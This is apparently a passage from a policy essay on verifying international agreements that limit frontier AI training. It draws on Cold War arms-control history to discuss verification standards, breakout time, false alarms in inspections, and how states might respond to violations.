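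The 1974 negotiators chose a limit that instruments could more or less check. An AI agreement could do the same by capping only very large training runs or data centres, but it would permit smaller runs, which may also be dangerous.

### Adequate and effective verification

During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to cancel out the advantage. By this standard, a few hidden missiles would not matter much if each side already had a thousand.

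The Reagan administration thought the standard too weak. It believed that the Soviet Union broke some rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring these violations would be politically damaging. It therefore asked for "effective verification", which would also catch smaller violations. The Congressional Research Service finds that, in practice, the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, testified in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force of banned missiles without the United States getting some sign of it.

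Some conservatives wanted more than that. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, called for prompt access to any site that might be producing banned missiles. Dewey's best evidence was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody was looking there. But Dewey added that even inspections anywhere might not be enough, since the missiles were small and the country was vast. For someone who holds this view, no number of inspections is enough, and the only choice is whether to have a treaty at all.

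Governments have also accepted weaker verification when they expected less cheating. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then America's defence secretary, defended a treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions, saying neither side had an interest in evading it. American officials are unlikely to say the same about China and frontier AI.

The 1970s standard is sensible to borrow, but it requires governments to agree on what counts as significant. One extra warhead makes little difference to a country with more than a thousand. An extra training run might make no difference either, or it might produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent. People who fear that outcome will want to detect almost every violation, even if they accept the lower standard in principle.

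### Detection time and breakout time

Verification needs to detect a violation while there is still time to respond. If a violation has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, the chance that it is still undetected is 53% after six months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years. Whether that is soon enough depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain an advantage that matters.

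| Breakout time | Chance that a violation with a 10% monthly risk lasts that long | Monthly risk needed to catch 90% of violations in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73% | 54% |
| 6 months | 53% | 32% |
| 1 year | 28% | 17% |
| 3 years | 2% | 6% |
| 10 years | Almost zero | 2% |

Published estimates of the breakout time cover most of this range. Plan A estimates that a secret Chinese project would need more than a decade. If that is right, even slow and patchy monitoring would probably be enough.

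*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, estimates that AI developers are only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement at the current pace. It proposes keeping every developer two to three years away from dangerous AI, following the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The extra time is a margin for error. Because AI helps to build better AI, progress may speed up towards the end, and an estimated three years could turn out to be one. To gain that much time, the essay would probably have developers destroy the weights of some of the strongest existing models. Governments could also get about the same breakout time by allowing stronger models with fewer chips, or weaker models with more chips.

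In Gan's model, the time available to detect cheating shrinks as stocks of chips grow, even while everyone complies. A country six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader if it started immediately, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. To detect 90% of attempts before they succeed, the monthly chance of detection would have to rise from 17% at the start of the pause to 33% after two years.

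Deterring an attempt to cheat takes much less monitoring than stopping one. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery within the first 12 months, or about 3% a month, is enough to make cheating unattractive. A rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The two countries in this example would not pay for much more monitoring, because finding more than about 5% of violations a month would cost them more than they gain from the pause. They could therefore afford enough monitoring to deter a calculating rival, but not enough to stop a determined one. The pause breaks down in the nineteenth month, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone the breakdown to the thirty-second month. Gan's payoffs are invented, so the difference between deterring and preventing matters more than the particular dates.

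The monthly figures assume that every month brings a new chance of discovery. But a cheat who has found a blind spot, as the builders of the Krasnoyarsk radar had, may face almost no risk until somebody thinks to look there. In that case, waiting longer adds little assurance.

The other side also needs time to act. If breakout takes six months and a government needs three months to confirm the violation and restart its own work, only three months are left for detection, and the monthly risk of detection needed in the table rises from 32% to 54%. Restarting would be fairly quick if the government's companies had kept their chips, but would take longer if they had scrapped them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months.

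A state could also break out legally by withdrawing from the agreement. Most treaties that allow withdrawal require notice, and the notice period would have to be at least as long as the other states need to rebuild. Four months' notice would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the same paper cites.

### When most alarms are false

Inspectors can detect violations sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then wrongly suspect more parties that are complying. Suppose they monitor 10,000 data centres, 1% of which are in violation, and their system flags 90% of those and 5% of the compliant ones. It will flag 90 sites in violation and 495 compliant sites, so only about 15% of the flagged sites will be in violation.

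A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise that to 77%, but it would miss another nine cheats. If the same hardware fault can trigger both tests, the second adds very little.

False alarms use up inspections, as earthquakes would have done in 1963. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for 20 challenge inspections a year. If inspectors used them on flagged sites chosen at random, about 17 visits would go to honest owners, and each could expose secrets without uncovering any cheating. The inspectors would still almost certainly find at least one of the 100 cheats. But a state may need only one forbidden site. If only one of the 10,000 sites were forbidden, the system would flag about 500 honest sites, and the 20 visits would have less than a 4% chance of finding the cheat. Challenge inspections are therefore much better at deterring widespread cheating than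 at deterring a single secret project, unless other evidence narrows the search. A state could also set off false alarms on purpose to waste its rival's inspections.

An alarm that is wrong 85% of the time may justify questions but hardly a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. Inspectors could then examine the suspicious site more intensively, and after that ask to see information that the agreement normally protects. In an extreme case, they could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its computers during the investigation, which would be very expensive for an innocent owner. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't commit a large violation through a series of small, doubtful ones.

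People should draw different conclusions from the same alarm depending on how much they already trust the rival. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of cheating should now think 15%, while someone who started at 50% should now think 95%. If the system raises no alarm, the first person can put the chance of cheating at about 0.1%, but the second should still put it at nearly 10%. Both are reasoning correctly, so a domestic opponent of a deal can see a clean inspection report and still ask for more inspections without being inconsistent.

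American politicians split in this way over the test ban. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. Better detection would not answer some opponents' objections to an AI agreement. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up.

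A wrong accusation also makes the next one less believable. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic "Yellow Rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, but it failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts (2001) writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that many of them concluded they could not trust America to get its evidence right. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

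### What happens after detection

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. With the scores used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a one-third chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, but only because the other party always responded. If it responds half the time, the chance of detection has to be two thirds. If it responds less than a third of the time, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection is certain.

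Iklé distinguished responses to cheating that restore the balance from those that punish. If the injured country merely rebuilds the weapons it gave up, a country that cheats may be no worse off than before the treaty if it is caught, and it gains an advantage if it isn't. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response, such as a larger and lasting military build-up, would leave the cheat worse off than if it had never cheated. But the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and accept a more dangerous rivalry, so the cheat may doubt that it will respond this way.

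History gives states some reason to think they could get away with cheating. Dewey complained in 1987 that Moscow had faced almost no penalty for its violations. Roberts found few cases in which a serious violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and he called the handling of Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s largely "sordid". The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial exception. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to dismantle it, though by then Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted better relations with the West.

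Responding to a violation is difficult partly because it can end an agreement that still does some good. When Russia violated the INF Treaty, the United States considered building new missiles and leaving other arms treaties too. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports warnings from several analysts that leaving those other treaties would remove all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. Washington left the INF Treaty in 2019 but kept to New START's limits until that treaty expired. NIPP (2026) objects to this restraint, given what it considers Russian violations. The restraint was defensible if the violations did not threaten American security, but it also showed that a state could break some rules and keep the treaty's benefits.

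*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, discusses sanctions and the destruction of a violator's infrastructure. Sanctions may work too slowly if breakout takes only months. The United States also can't threaten to cut off advanced chips that it already refuses to sell to China. Destroying data centres would be quick, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be confident that the other would treat an attack as limited. The threat of an attack might be believable if the government making it thought catastrophe was imminent, but it would hardly be believable if that government had found only an unexplained gap in a computing log.

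Resuming development is the response most clearly within a government's own power, but it would make little sense for some agreements. If China broke a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, the United States would not want to respond by designing some itself, just as it did not revive its own biological weapons programme in response to the Soviet one. Any penalty would have to take another form, such as trade or diplomatic measures.

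If a rival breaks a pause in development, an obvious response is to restart, but the injured country might not want to. In Gan's model, restarting is worthwhile only if the strategic position the country would recover is worth more than the added expense and danger. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40% if both do, and on those figures restarting is the better choice. But if the chance with both racing were above about 53% and the other figures stayed the same, the injured country would do better to stay paused and accept its disadvantage, and a rival that knew this could cheat openly. So the governments that most fear an AI race, and have the strongest reason to want a pause, may find it hardest to convince a rival that they would restart if it cheated.

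If the parties agreed on the consequences of a breach beforehand, as in Daley's scheme, they could choose a smaller response than a return to an unrestricted race. For instance, if one side refused an inspection, the other could resume one specified training run. That threat would be easier to believe.
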